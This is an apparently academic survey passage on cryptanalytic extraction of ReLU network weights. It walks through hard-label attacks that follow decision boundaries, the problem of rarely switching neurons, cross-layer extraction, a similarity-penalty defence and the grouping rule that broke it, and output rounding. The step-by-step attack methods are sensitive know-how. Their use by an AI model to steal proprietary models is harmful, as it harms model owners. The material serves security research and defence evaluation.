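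The extra outputs improve precision instead. In 32-bit arithmetic, combining all the outputs reduced the error in the direction of the weights by a factor of about 13 for random weights and 18 for weights trained on MNIST, without any extra queries. In 64-bit arithmetic, every method already found the direction almost exactly.

An attacker can get more precision by making more queries. Abad and colleagues' most elaborate method used about 200,000 queries per point in 64-bit arithmetic, 128 times as many as the basic one, and reduced the largest error in any weight or bias from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁵. The number of queries used to measure a single hyperplane can therefore vary more than a hundredfold with the required precision, whereas quadrupling the number of hyperplanes in the 2020 experiments raised the total number of queries about fivefold.

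In 32-bit arithmetic, the elaborate method no longer helped. It relies on taking long steps within one linear region, and rounding errors hid the region's borders. Abad and colleagues checked a similar long-step method and found that about half of the steps it accepted had crossed into another region.

In 16-bit arithmetic, fewer than 3% of the attempted crossings were usable. For trained weights, even the best method recovered directions with a median error of 0.33, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is at right angles to the true direction. These networks had at most 32 critical hyperplanes, and the same methods had measured them almost perfectly in 64-bit arithmetic.

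## Measurements of how critical points are spread over neurons

The coupon-collector estimate assumes that each critical point an attacker finds is equally likely to belong to any neuron. In trained networks, these points can be spread extremely unevenly over neurons, and one neuron with very few reachable critical points can account for most of the effort of an attack. The most detailed measurements come from the hard-label setting, where the attacker sees only the predicted class and can find even fewer critical points.

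### Following the decision boundary

The small network of A, B and C becomes a classifier if it answers "dog" when its output f(x) is above 1.5 and "cat" otherwise. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 1.5. The 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues follows this boundary and looks for places where it changes direction.

The attacker starts with two inputs that have different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them to find a point on the boundary, for example (0.2, 1.3). The attacker then takes a small random step and searches again to find a second boundary point nearby. The line through the two points gives the direction of the boundary, and the attacker follows it until the labels show that it has left the boundary. In this example, the attacker moves along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 to (0.5, 1), where C switches and the boundary turns onto the line 5x₁ + 2x₂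 = 4.5. This is an intersection point because it lies on both the decision boundary and C's critical hyperplane.

Next, the attacker measures the direction perpendicular to the boundary on each side of the turn. They step slightly off the boundary and use binary search to find how far they must move along each coordinate to return to it. This gives the directions (1, 1) on one side and (5, 2) on the other. The attacker can learn the gradients' directions from labels but not their lengths, so they can't subtract one gradient from the other as they would with raw outputs.

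A second intersection point on the same hyperplane solves this problem. The boundary also meets C's line at (1.5, −1), and the only line through both points is 2x₁ + x₂ = 2. With 784 inputs, the two flat pieces of boundary on either side of a turn meet in a 782-dimensional set, which lies inside the neuron's 783-dimensional hyperplane. One intersection point therefore leaves a single direction undetermined, and a second point from the same first-layer neuron usually determines it.

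The attacker doesn't know in advance which critical points come from the same neuron. If two points come from the same first-layer neuron, their 782-dimensional sets together span only 783 dimensions, whereas sets from different neurons span all 784. For deeper layers, the attacker first passes the points through the layers already recovered and then makes a similar comparison.

To find a neuron's sign, Carlini and colleagues walk along the boundary in both directions from an intersection point and measure how far they get before a neuron in a later layer switches. On the active side, the neuron passes its change on to later layers, so neurons there tend to switch sooner. Their rough theory predicts that later neurons change about 1.4 times as fast on the active side, and they measured a ratio of about 1.2. Because the difference is small, they took votes from at least 100 points per neuron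 in the first and last hidden layers and at least 1,000 in the two middle ones.

The test network was trained on CIFAR-10 and has three hidden layers of 256 neurons and one of 64. It has 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. The attack recovered most weights to 18 or more bits of precision and found every sign correctly. Signature recovery took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors, and sign recovery took about 8.5 hours.

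This test showed that each step works, but it wasn't a complete attack from labels alone. Carlini and colleagues calculated the boundary's directions from the network's real weights, assumed they had recovered all earlier layers perfectly, and left out the time needed to group the points. They estimated that comparing a million points pair by pair would take weeks.

### Critical points that labels don't reveal

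An attacker who sees only labels can find a neuron only if the decision boundary crosses its hyperplane. Suppose the owner of the small network lowers the threshold for "dog" from 1.5 to 0.5. The output is at least 1 everywhere on C's line, so the new boundary does not cross it. The boundary consists of two pieces, with C inactive along one and active along the other. It has four corners, all on the lines of A and B.

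The hidden layer hasn't changed, so the network still has three hyperplanes and seven regions. But the attacker can now find intersection points for only two of the three neurons. The total number of critical points is the wrong measure in this setting, because nearly all of them lie away from the boundary and can't be detected from the labels. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can't recover a neuron that doesn't affect the boundary, but they consider this unlikely in normally trained networks.

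They did find that some neurons are much harder to reach than others. A few thousand intersection points were enough to recover the early layers of their CIFAR-10 network, but later layers could require millions. They attribute this to "almost dead" neurons, which are very rarely active. To learn the weights on such a neuron's outgoing connections, the attacker needs intersection points at which the neuron is active, and these are scarce.

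### Persistent and dead neurons

A dead neuron is almost always inactive on the attacker's inputs, and a persistent neuron is almost always active. Some neurons never switch on any input, so they have no critical points. For example, a second-layer neuron with the total ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + 1 is always active, because the first layer's outputs are never negative and the total is therefore at least 1.

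In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) measured how common such neurons are. They trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, five on MNIST and five on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Average accuracy was 94.7% on MNIST and 84.8% on Fashion-MNIST. They then recorded how often each neuron was active on up to a billion random inputs.

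Each layer has a neuron that was active least often and one that was inactive least often. Both of these minimum rates fell roughly exponentially with depth, even in an untrained network. In some deep layers, at least one neuron never switched during the test. Its true rate may not be zero, since the test couldn't detect rates far below one divided by the number of inputs.

They also collected a million intersection points and worked out which neuron each one belonged to. A neuron's discovery rate is its share of these points. Ito and colleagues compared it with the neuron's switching probability,

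2p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the neuron is active on a random input. This is the chance that the neuron is active on one of two random inputs and inactive on the other. It is 0.5 for a neuron that is active half the time, about 0.02 for one that is active 1% of the time, and about 0.000002 for one that is active once in a million inputs.

The discovery rate was close to proportional to the switching probability. This makes sense because the hyperplane of a neuron that rarely switches cuts off only a small part of the inputs the attacker samples, and a walk along the decision boundary seldom enters that part. Since the formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p, persistent neurons are as hard to find as dead ones.

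Carlini and colleagues concluded that the number of queries their attack needs grows only polynomially with the size of the network. This holds only if the attack can find every neuron within a polynomial number of queries. If the lowest switching probability falls exponentially with depth, the number of points needed to find the rarest neuron grows exponentially too.

These rates depend on the inputs, and a different way of sampling them might make some neurons switch more often. Sampling inputs farther from the origin wouldn't do this in the untrained network, because all its biases are zero. Doubling an input therefore doubles every neuron's total without changing its sign. Training can change the biases, so this holds only approximately for the trained networks.

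The networks were also plain fully connected ones, deeper than most that people have attacked this way. Batch normalization would probably make extreme rates less common. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no persistent neurons in their network with eight hidden layers.

### One rare neuron among 256

A single rare neuron can greatly increase the number of critical points an attacker needs. Suppose that one of 256 neurons supplies a millionth of the points and the other 255 share the rest equally. On average, the attacker finds those 255 neurons after about 1,560 points but needs about a million to find the last one. If all 256 neurons were equally likely, the attacker would need about 1,568 points on average, although the hyperplane count is 256 in both cases.

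The number of points needed also varies widely around the average. After a million points, there is still a 37% chance that the attacker hasn't found the rare neuron. To bring this chance down to 1%, they need about 4.6 million points. The hard-label attack requires at least two intersection points per neuron, which takes two million points on average.

A neuron doesn't have to be very extreme to cause this. Suppose discovery rates are exactly proportional to switching probabilities, and the other 255 neurons are each active on half of the inputs. A neuron supplies a millionth of the points if it is either active or inactive on only about one input in 16,000.

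Suppose the rare neuron's hyperplane moves so far away that the attacker can't submit any input that lies on it. The hyperplane count falls from 256 to 255, and finding the neuron's critical points goes from slow to impossible. Here, having fewer reachable critical points makes it harder to recover all the weights, while the counting argument implies it should be easier.

### Why only persistent neurons cause trouble

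An attacker who never finds a neuron has to treat its weights as zero. This is harmless for a dead neuron, which outputs zero on nearly every input. But a persistent neuron passes its total on to the next layer, and this total changes with the input, so an attacker who leaves the neuron out gets the next layer wrong.

The second-layer neuron D from the earlier example shows the difference. Suppose the first layer contains only A and B, and the attacker submits only inputs where x₁ is positive, so that A is persistent. D's total is then

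x₁ + ReLU(x₂) − 3,

and its critical points include (1, 2) and (2, 1). An attacker who has missed A knows only B's output, which is 2 at the first point and 1 at the second. They look for a weight w and a bias b that make D's total zero at both points, which requires 2w + b = 0 and w + b = 0. The only solution is to set both to zero, which isn't a neuron at all.

If every input had a negative x₁ instead, A would be dead. D's critical points would then all lie at x₂ = 3, where B outputs 3. The attacker would conclude that D's total is a multiple of ReLU(x₂) − 3, which is correct for these inputs.

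In a larger network, an attacker can usually find weights that nearly fit the points but are slightly wrong. Ito and colleagues measured this error by pretending that they couldn't recover one persistent neuron in the ninth layer. They then recovered neurons in the tenth layer and compared the direction of each neuron's recovered weights with the true direction. Using more intersection points reduced the error at first, but the improvement levelled off, so an attacker can't remove the error just by collecting more points.

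They repeated this for widths from 16 to 256 neurons. Each doubling of the width reduced the error by a factor of about 2.2 on MNIST and 2.8 on Fashion-MNIST, so missing a single neuron was less of a problem for the attacker in wider networks. A likely reason is that each neuron contributes a smaller part of the next layer's input in a wider layer.

The experiment may understate the damage, because Ito and colleagues assumed that the attacker could still group the intersection points correctly. In practice, a missing neuron can also disrupt the comparison used to decide which points belong together. They expect persistent neurons to cause the same kind of error in the raw-output setting, since attackers can't measure a bend that never occurs on their inputs.

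### Recovering persistent neurons from the next layer

Ito and colleagues also found a way around the problem with a method they call cross-layer extraction. As long as a neuron stays active, its ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so its output is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias. The attacker can therefore skip the neuron and connect the layer before it directly to the layer after it.

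In the example with A persistent, the attacker looks for numbers w, u₁, u₂ and c such that

w·ReLU(x₂) + u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + c = 0

at all of D's critical points. The first term is B's contribution, and the next two stand in for the missing neuron. The points (3, −1) and (3, −2) differ only in x₂, and B is inactive at both, so u₂ must be zero. Either of these points then gives 3u₁ + c = 0, and the point (1, 2) gives 2w + u₁ + c = 0. Together these equations mean that w = u₁ and c = −3u₁, so D's total is a multiple of ReLU(x₂) + x₁ − 3. The attacker has recovered both D's weight on B and the direction of A's weights without ever seeing A switch.

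This worked only because B was active at some of the points and inactive at others. If x₂ had been positive at every point, ReLU(x₂) would have equalled x₂, and the attacker couldn't have separated w from u₂. In a full network, the attacker therefore needs each ordinary neuron in the skipped layer to be active at some critical points and inactive at others. The attacker must also compare more points at once to decide which belong together. In tests on MNIST networks, comparing three points was enough with 128 or 256 neurons per layer, and comparing four was enough with 64.

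Ito and colleagues used intersection points from the fifth layer to test the method on networks with layers of 64, 128 and 256 neurons, whose fourth layers had 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons respectively. In each case, they recovered as many independent directions as there were persistent neurons. These directions spanned almost exactly the same space as the true weights, and the largest angle between the two spaces was about 10⁻⁸.

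Cross-layer extraction doesn't reveal a persistent neuron's sign or bias. For example, if A's total were x₁ + 5 and D's bias were −8 instead of −3, D would behave the same on these inputs. When a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker recovers only mixtures of their weights and can't separate them by neuron. These gaps don't affect the copy's outputs as long as the neurons stay active. But the attacker also doesn't learn where the neurons would switch off, so the copy can be wrong on inputs where they do.

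If n neurons are each inactive with probability at most ε, and m others are each active with probability at most ε, the copy is correct on a random input with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε, provided the rest of the extraction is exact. With 20 such neurons and an ε of one in a million, this probability is at least 99.998%. An attacker can therefore skip the search for the neurons that switch most rarely if the copy only has to work on typical inputs, but still has to find where they switch if the copy must give the same outputs on every input.

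Ito and colleagues call both their attack and the original one theoretical, because they assume the attacker can measure intersection points without error. They leave open whether either attack would still work when rounding errors build up over many layers.

### Complete attacks from labels

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes the first complete hard-label extraction of trained deep networks, which used only the predicted classes. Each of the four target networks had 784 inputs, 10 outputs and either four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The last column shows how often the copy predicted the same class as the original on 100,000 random inputs.

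| Network | Intersection points | Queries | Hidden neurons recovered | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 98.477% |
| Fashion-MNIST, four layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 100.000% |
| MNIST, six layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 93 of 96 | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST, six layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 95 of 96 | 99.744% |

The neurons they didn't recover were either dead or active on at most 1% of random inputs. They found no persistent neurons, which suggests that these are uncommon in networks this small. The four-layer MNIST network had the lowest agreement even though they recovered all its neurons, so its disagreement probably comes from numerical errors.

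Going from four to six layers added 50% more neurons but increased the number of queries about twentyfold. Nearly all the queries were used to collect intersection points, at around 265,000 queries per point for both networks, so the increase came from collecting 20 times as many points. Ito and colleagues chose the number of points in advance, so these counts don't show exactly how many points each network required, but the researchers say that 20,000 may be too few for six layers.

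The interface also mattered more than the number of neurons. The raw-output attack by Liu and colleagues used 2²⁸·⁴⁸ queries to recover signatures from a network with 128 hidden neurons. The hard-label attack used about 280 times as many on networks with 96. The two attacks differ in other ways too, but ranking these networks by their number of hyperplanes would put them in the wrong order by queries needed.

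One obstacle was that many random inputs produced the same few combinations of active neurons in the deeper layers, which gave the decision boundary long flat stretches when viewed from a middle layer. Several intersection points can then lie on the same stretch, and the attacker may mistake the boundary for a neuron's hyperplane. Ito and colleagues removed these false neurons by comparing each candidate with the boundary directions already measured. More linear regions would have broken up the flat stretches and made this mistake less likely.

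They also replaced the slow method for finding signs. The direction perpendicular to the boundary includes a contribution from a neuron's own weights only on the active side of that neuron's hyperplane. In the small network, (5, 2) is more closely aligned with C's weights (2, 1) than (1, 1) is. A single point can be misleading in a large network, so they compared the alignment over 50 points per neuron and corrected for the directions of the other neurons in the layer. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons, compared with 337 for the older method on the same points. The new method needs no extra queries because the attacker has already measured these directions.

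Carlini and colleagues later added their own complete attack to their paper and ran it on a network they had built for it. According to Ito and colleagues, this network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons, with biases set so that each neuron is active on about half of the sampled inputs. That gives every neuron a switching probability close to 0.5, the highest possible value. The network is therefore close to the equal-probability case and doesn't test how well the attack works on neurons that rarely switch.

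### Faster grouping

The remaining bottleneck in the 2024 attack was deciding which intersection points belong to the same neuron. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) made this step faster. A neuron's weights lie in the plane formed by the two boundary directions at its intersection point. If two points belong to the same neuron, their planes share a line, so the attacker can compare four directions instead of hundreds. A faster version computes an approximate signature from each point and checks whether two signatures are nearly parallel. This version grouped 2,000 points in about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the original method.

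Chen and colleagues tested signature recovery from labels alone on an MNIST network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons:

| Layer | Neurons recovered | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64 of 64 | 2²⁴·³⁰ (21 million) | 3 minutes |
| Second | 64 of 64 | 2³⁰·⁷⁶ (1.8 billion) | 4.2 hours |
| Third | 26 of 64 | 2³²·¹⁸ (4.9 billion) | 6.6 hours |

They stopped early on the third layer to keep the experiment practical. Every layer has the same number of neurons, yet the second took 88 times as many queries as the first.

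They also attacked the first two layers of the CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and colleagues had used, again calculating the boundary's directions from the real weights. With 100,000 intersection points, they recovered all 256 signatures in the first layer and 238 of 256 in the second. They note that recovering nearly dead neurons in deeper layers typically takes millions of points. Faster grouping makes it practical to process that many points, but the attacker still has to make the queries to collect them.

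## Defences that changed the geometry, and the attacks on them

When one network takes more work to extract than another, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the hyperplanes, the number of inputs or the depth. Testing a defence is closer to a controlled experiment, because the defender takes an architecture that an attack can already extract, trains it so that its hyperplanes lie differently, and runs the same attack again. In the best-documented experiment of this kind, the defence seemed to make extraction at least twelve times slower. Other researchers then changed one rule in the attack and recovered every neuron's signature in the protected layer.

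### Training neurons to be alike

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, trained the neurons in a layer to have similar weights, so that their hyperplanes would nearly coincide. They reasoned that if several neurons always switched together, the attacker could never measure one alone. This approach is the opposite of parasitic layers, which add hyperplanes.

Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the network's prediction error. Kurian and Aysu added a penalty for dissimilar neurons:

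loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of squared weight differences between neurons in the same layer).

For example, two neurons with weights (2, 1) and (2, 1.2) add 0² + 0.2² = 0.04 to the sum. The number λ sets how much similarity matters relative to accuracy. To limit the loss of accuracy, the defender can apply the penalty to only some pairs of neurons, or only to the first layer, since the attacker has to recover that layer first. The penalty doesn't change the network's size, so answering a query takes no extra work.

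The penalty doesn't measure the distance between hyperplanes directly. Halving all of a layer's weights and biases and doubling its outgoing weights cuts the penalty to a quarter without moving any hyperplane. In one protected network the first-layer weights shrank, with their variance falling from 0.43 to 0.08, but this alone doesn't show that the hyperplanes moved closer together.

To show why similarity should stop the attack, Kurian and Aysu use a network of two neurons without biases:

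f(x) = c₁·ReLU(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) + c₂·ReLU(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂).

If both neurons switch within the attacker's step, the slope changes by c₁a₁ + c₂b₁ along x₁ and by c₁a₂ + c₂b₂ along x₂. The attacker divides the second change by the first and gets

(c₁a₂ + c₂b₂) / (c₁a₁ + c₂b₁)

instead of the first neuron's true ratio, a₂/a₁.

Adding a neuron F that resembles C to the small network of A, B and C shows the effect. F's total is 2x₁ + 1.2x₂ − 2.2 and its outgoing weight is 1. The lines of C and F cross at (0.5, 1), where the attacker measures −3·(2, 1) + 1·(2, 1.2) = (−4, −1.8). The ratio of the second component to the first is 0.45, which matches neither C's 0.5 nor F's 0.6.

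Kurian and Aysu derive their formula for neurons with identical weights, but that is the one case in which mixing does not mislead the attacker. If b₁ = a₁ and b₂ = a₂, the factor c₁ + c₂ cancels, leaving the correct ratio, a₂/a₁. Mixing misleads the attacker only if the weights differ and the neurons still switch within the same small step.

They tested the defence on 13 networks that earlier attacks could extract, six trained on random data and seven on MNIST. The table shows the MNIST networks. The two rows for 784-64⁽²⁾-1 come from separate training runs.

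| Network | Accuracy without defence | Change with defence (percentage points) | Extraction time without defence | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-8⁽²⁾-1 | 70.34% | −0.32 | 14 min | 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-16⁽²⁾-1 | 74.40% | +0.74 | 23 min | 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-32⁽²⁾-1 | 86.37% | +0.83 | 48 min | 10⁻⁷ |
| 784-64⁽²⁾-1 | 91.41% | −0.37 | 1 h 49 min | 10⁻⁶ |
| 784-64⁽²⁾-1 | 91.48% | −0.31 | 1 h 37 min | 10⁻⁶ |
| 784-16⁽³⁾-1 | 84.93% | +0.43 | 46 min | 10⁻⁹ |
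| 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | 88.67% | −0.92 | 3 h 8 min | 10⁻⁹ |

The slowest of the 13 unprotected networks took about four hours to extract. With the defence, the attack extracted none of the 13 within the 48-hour limit.

### Measuring the space between hyperplanes

A time limit doesn't measure how much harder a network has become to extract, so Kurian and Aysu also proposed a way to calculate it. They take two neurons and calculate the share of the input space that lies between their hyperplanes, where one neuron is active and the other isn't. They treat this share as the probability that the attack succeeds. In NC State's press release for the work, *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, Aysu says the method can be used to judge a model's robustness without running attacks for days.

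For two inputs that each range from l to u, the formula is

P = (|K| / 2) × (l² + u²) / (u − l)², where K = b₁/b₂ − a₁/a₂.

K is the difference between the slopes of the two lines. With more inputs, adding up one such term for every input but the last gives an upper bound. For a whole layer, the calculation uses the pair of neurons whose weights differ most.

This measure is an alternative to counting, because it can change while the counts stay the same. The four lines of A, B, C and F form 11 regions. If F's line turns towards C's around their crossing point, P falls steadily to zero, but the network keeps four hyperplanes and 11 regions until the two lines coincide. In 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1, the defence reduced P from 0.74 to 0.0017, a 435-fold drop that would not necessarily change either count.

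However, P is the chance that a random input lands between the two hyperplanes, whereas an attacker searches for a point on one hyperplane and needs the other to be more than a step away. For C and F without their biases, which the formula ignores, and with both inputs ranging from −1 to 1, the formula gives P = 8.3%. The exact share is 2.5%; the formula gives a higher figure because it also counts area outside the square. But with a step of 10⁻⁵ along x₁, the attacker would cross both lines only where x₂ is within 0.0001 of zero, so the other 99.99% of C's critical points would give a clean measurement.

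The formula also errs because it leaves out the biases. Two parallel hyperplanes have K = 0 however far apart they are, so the formula predicts that the attack is certain to fail. It makes the opposite error when two neurons share a hyperplane but are active on opposite sides of it. Their states differ on every input, so P is 1, but they switch at the same points and the attacker sees a single bend.

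Judging a layer by its most different pair of neurons is also odd. An attacker who wants the whole layer has to tell every neuron from every other, so the most similar pair should be the obstacle.

### Where the attack had failed

The 48-hour test couldn't show at which stage the attack broke down. Wu and colleagues separately examined whether similar neurons switch together when the attacker probes them and whether the attack then groups the measurements correctly.

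If the attacker takes a step of length ε from a critical point of one neuron, a second neuron in the same layer also switches if its total at that point is smaller in size than ε times the rate at which the total changes along the step. On C's line, F's total is 0.2·(x₂ − 1) and changes at a rate of 2 along x₁, so with ε = 10⁻⁵, F switches only where x₂ is within 0.0001 of 1. Similar weights make the second neuron's total small near the crossing, but not everywhere.

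Wu and colleagues checked this on six of the protected MNIST networks, using the models Kurian and Aysu released. They took between 74 and 192 critical points in each network and probed each point in 1,571 directions, for a total of about 1.6 million probes per step length. At three step lengths from 10⁻⁵·⁵ to 10⁻⁴·⁵, no probe crossed two first-layer hyperplanes. At 10⁻⁴, 15 did, all in the same network. Such crossings occurred in all six networks only at 10⁻³, where they affected at most 3.4% of probes. The 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 network, which had the 435-fold drop in P, had no such crossings up to 10⁻⁴.

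The attack had gone wrong at the next stage, where it decides whether two measurements come from the same neuron. It divides each set of weights by one of its entries and counts how many of the results agree. With 784 inputs, ten agreements were enough for a match, even if the other 774 values differed. The rule is lenient because in deeper layers each measurement lacks some of the weights. Carlini and colleagues had noted in 2020 that this kind of matching works only if no two neurons have too many weights in the same proportion, but the penalty tends to produce such neurons.

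The attack then puts everything connected by a chain of matches into one group, so a single false match can merge two neurons. In the four protected networks with two hidden layers, false matches connected all the neurons in the first layer. Unprotected networks of the same sizes had no false matches.

Kurian and Aysu reported that the attack collects critical points until it has as many groups as the layer has neurons, and that protected networks gave too few groups. They attributed this to neurons sharing a signature. But under the old rule, extra points also create more chances for false matches, so there was little reason to expect a longer run to succeed.

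Such a weak penalty may have been enough because MNIST pixels near the corners are black in almost every image. Their weights hardly affect the prediction error, so the penalty can pull them together without raising that error much. Ten such pixels could satisfy the matching rule. Networks of the same shape trained on random data, which has no blank corners, needed a λ 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. This fits the explanation, but neither paper tests it.

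### A different grouping rule

The replacement rule, SimBreak, compares all the weights that two measurements have in common. It scales one set of weights to bring it as close as possible to the other, then divides the remaining difference by the length of the unscaled set. The result is the sine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which is zero for two perfect measurements of the same neuron, even if their signs are opposite.

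For C and F, the measured weights might be (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.6). Multiplying F's weights by 1.3/1.36 ≈ 0.956 brings them closest to C's, leaving a difference of 7.7% of the length of C's weight vector. That is far larger than the error in a first-layer measurement, so the rule treats C and F as separate neurons.

SimBreak then applies the same multiplier to the biases. This separates neurons with parallel hyperplanes, such as those with totals 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 and 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, which cannot be told apart by their weights alone.

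The attack recovered none of the first-layer signatures in the six protected networks with the old rule, and all of them with SimBreak. The largest relative error among the recovered signatures was 2⁻²²·²⁷, or about one part in five million.

| Protected network | False matches under the old rule | Critical points with SimBreak | Points per first-layer neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-8⁽²⁾-1 | 83 | 27 | 3.4 |
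| 784-16⁽²⁾-1 | 337 | 52 | 3.2 |
| 784-32⁽²⁾-1 | 12,338 | 97 | 3.0 |
| 784-64⁽²⁾-1 | 50,074 | 200 | 3.1 |
| 784-16⁽³⁾-1 | not reported | 50 | 3.1 |
| 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | not reported | 56 | 3.5 |

The number of critical points grew almost in proportion to the number of first-layer neurons. Hyperplane count therefore tracks this part of the extraction work well, even when a defence has pushed the hyperplanes together. Wu and colleagues don't give figures for unprotected networks, so the defence may still have added some work.

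### What the break leaves open

Wu and colleagues recovered only the signatures in the first layer. They did not find the signs, recover the deeper layers or produce a working copy. If the defender protected only the first layer, the deeper ones should be no harder than usual to recover once that layer is known, but nobody has demonstrated this.

If the defence still protects anything, it is most likely the neurons' signs. Foerster and colleagues had found that signs are hardest to determine for neurons with similar weights, which was one of the observations behind the defence. To find C's sign, the attacker can try to change C's total while keeping F's fixed. Raising C's total by 1 this way takes a move of (3, −5), which is 13 times as long as the shortest move that raises it by 1 when F's total is allowed to change. The attacker can scale the move down, but small errors in the recovered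 weights then have a larger effect. This may not matter much if the weights are accurate to one part in five million.

The tests also left out networks with more than one protected layer and the networks trained on random data, which had the strongest penalties. Duan and Tang's method does not group measured signatures, so it might get around the defence in a different way, but their reported experiments use an ordinary network.

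None of the six networks seems to have contained exactly identical neurons. No grouping rule could tell such neurons apart, but an attacker could still build a functionally equivalent copy by replacing them with a single neuron that has their combined outgoing weight. The attacker would only have to accept fewer groups than the layer has neurons. Wu and colleagues suggest instead reusing the recovered signature for each of the identical neurons. If it is unclear which neurons are identical, the attacker can try several groupings and compare the resulting copies with the target, though this takes extra work.

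Nearly identical neurons add little protection. Replacing one neuron's total with another's changes the output by at most the difference between the totals, multiplied by the outgoing weight. If two neurons are so alike on every permitted input that the attacker can't separate them, merging them barely affects the copy. If the defender makes every neuron in a layer identical, the layer has only one hyperplane and is easier to extract than the original.

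### Rounding the outputs

Output rounding, by contrast, leaves every neuron's hyperplane where it was. In their 2026 MIT course report, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja rounded each output to the nearest multiple of 2¹⁻ᴺ, where N is the number of bits. The original 2020 attack succeeded in eight of nine runs at 64 bits and in none at 32 bits, although 32-bit rounding changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion on average.

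They also tried rounding the network's weights instead of its outputs. This moves the hyperplanes slightly, but the original attack still worked with 16-bit weights. Rounding the outputs, which hides their last digits but leaves the hyperplanes in place, stopped the attack completely.

The attack failed because it takes steps of about 10⁻⁵ and looks for tiny differences between answers. On the line x₂ = 1, for example, the output of A, B and C has a slope of 1 between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5. With N = 18, the answers are multiples of about 0.0000076. A step of 10⁻⁵ in each direction changes the answer by only two or three times that amount, so the attacker measures a slope of 0.76 or 1.14. A step of 0.1 in each direction changes it by about 26,000 times that amount and gives the slope to within 0.004%.

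Noman and colleagues built an attack that takes such long steps. It repeatedly quadruples the step until the output has moved by at least 64 multiples, and halves it whenever the output stops changing evenly, which means a neuron has switched. On networks with one hidden layer of 10 or 20 neurons, the attack worked in all six runs at 20 bits, five of six at 18 bits and one of six at 16 bits.

This is weak evidence, because the networks were tiny and a copy counted as a success if its average error was below 50% of the average size of the output. But the method suggests when the spacing of hyperplanes could matter. Coarser rounding requires longer steps, and each step has to fit inside one linear region, so when the regions are too small, more queries may not help. On a network with 80 inputs and 40 hidden neurons, the attack made 7.7 million queries at 32 bits, and at 16 bits it made 31.5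 million and still failed.

The results don't show that networks with more closely packed hyperplanes resist at finer rounding, although one would then expect them to. In a single run at 8 bits, the copy of a 10-15-15-1 network (30 hidden neurons in two layers) had an error of only about 11%, whereas all the networks with one hidden layer resisted at that level.

### Inferring hardness from a failed attack

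A failed attack doesn't set a lower limit on the work needed to extract a network, though a successful one sets an upper limit. In the protected network with 64 neurons per layer, the old attack had probably collected enough critical points. If each of its 50,074 false matches joined a different pair of points, it must have collected at least 317, and SimBreak needed only 200. Running the old attack for longer than 48 hours would have tested its faulty matching rule rather than how hard the network is to extract.

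Researchers have overcome other apparent obstacles to extraction. The fourth hidden layer looked almost impossible to extract until Liu and colleagues corrected two mistakes in the method. Carlini and colleagues listed noise and label-only answers among the measures that would "easily break" their 2020 attack, but label-only attacks now exist.

A fairer test lets the attacker know about the defence and change any part of the attack in response. Defenders know the true weights, so they can do much of this testing themselves. They can count how many probes cross two hyperplanes and how many matches join different neurons, as Wu and colleagues did, to find out which stage of the attack fails before deciding whether the failure is fundamental. Aysu expected attackers to eventually find a way around the defence, and they did so less than a year after its presentation at the NeurIPS conference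 in December 2025.

A measure of hardness checked only against existing attacks may fail against new ones. In the 2025 results, similarity between neurons was an excellent predictor, since all 13 protected networks resisted and all 13 unprotected ones fell. Wu and colleagues overturned that prediction for the first layer of the six protected networks they tried, just by changing the grouping rule. A count of hyperplanes or regions that matched one attack's failures would carry the same risk. A lower limit on the effort extraction takes has to come from a proof that covers every efficient attack. Gerault and colleagues gave such a proof for their filtered ciphers, but it assumed exact arithmetic.

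## Networks with shared weights or without critical points

The hyperplane count is a fair guide to how much work an attacker must do when every neuron has its own weights and every bend in the output comes from a ReLU. Convolutional networks don't meet the first condition, because hundreds of their neurons share one filter. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, often use smooth activation functions that never bend sharply, so they don't meet the second.

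### One filter, many hyperplanes

Without padding, a 5 by 5 filter fits into 24 × 24 = 576 positions on a 28 by 28 MNIST image. Each position is a neuron with its own critical hyperplane, and these hyperplanes have independent directions, so the layer has 2⁵⁷⁶ linear regions. But an attacker only has to learn 26 numbers, the filter's 25 weights and its bias.

An attacker can find the filter's weights, up to a multiplier, from one critical point. The attacker measures the bend in all 784 input directions and gets zero everywhere except in one 5 by 5 block, which holds the weights. By the estimates used earlier for one-layer networks, this takes about 50 queries to find the point and 3,135 to measure the bend. A fully connected layer with 576 neurons would require about 4,000 critical points and two million queries.

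In deeper layers, one critical point usually gives only some of the weights. If the neurons in a channel share a filter, the attacker can recover the missing weights from critical points of any neuron in that channel, but has to know where the filter was positioned. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*, find the position by comparing the pattern of zero and nonzero values with the pattern each position would produce.

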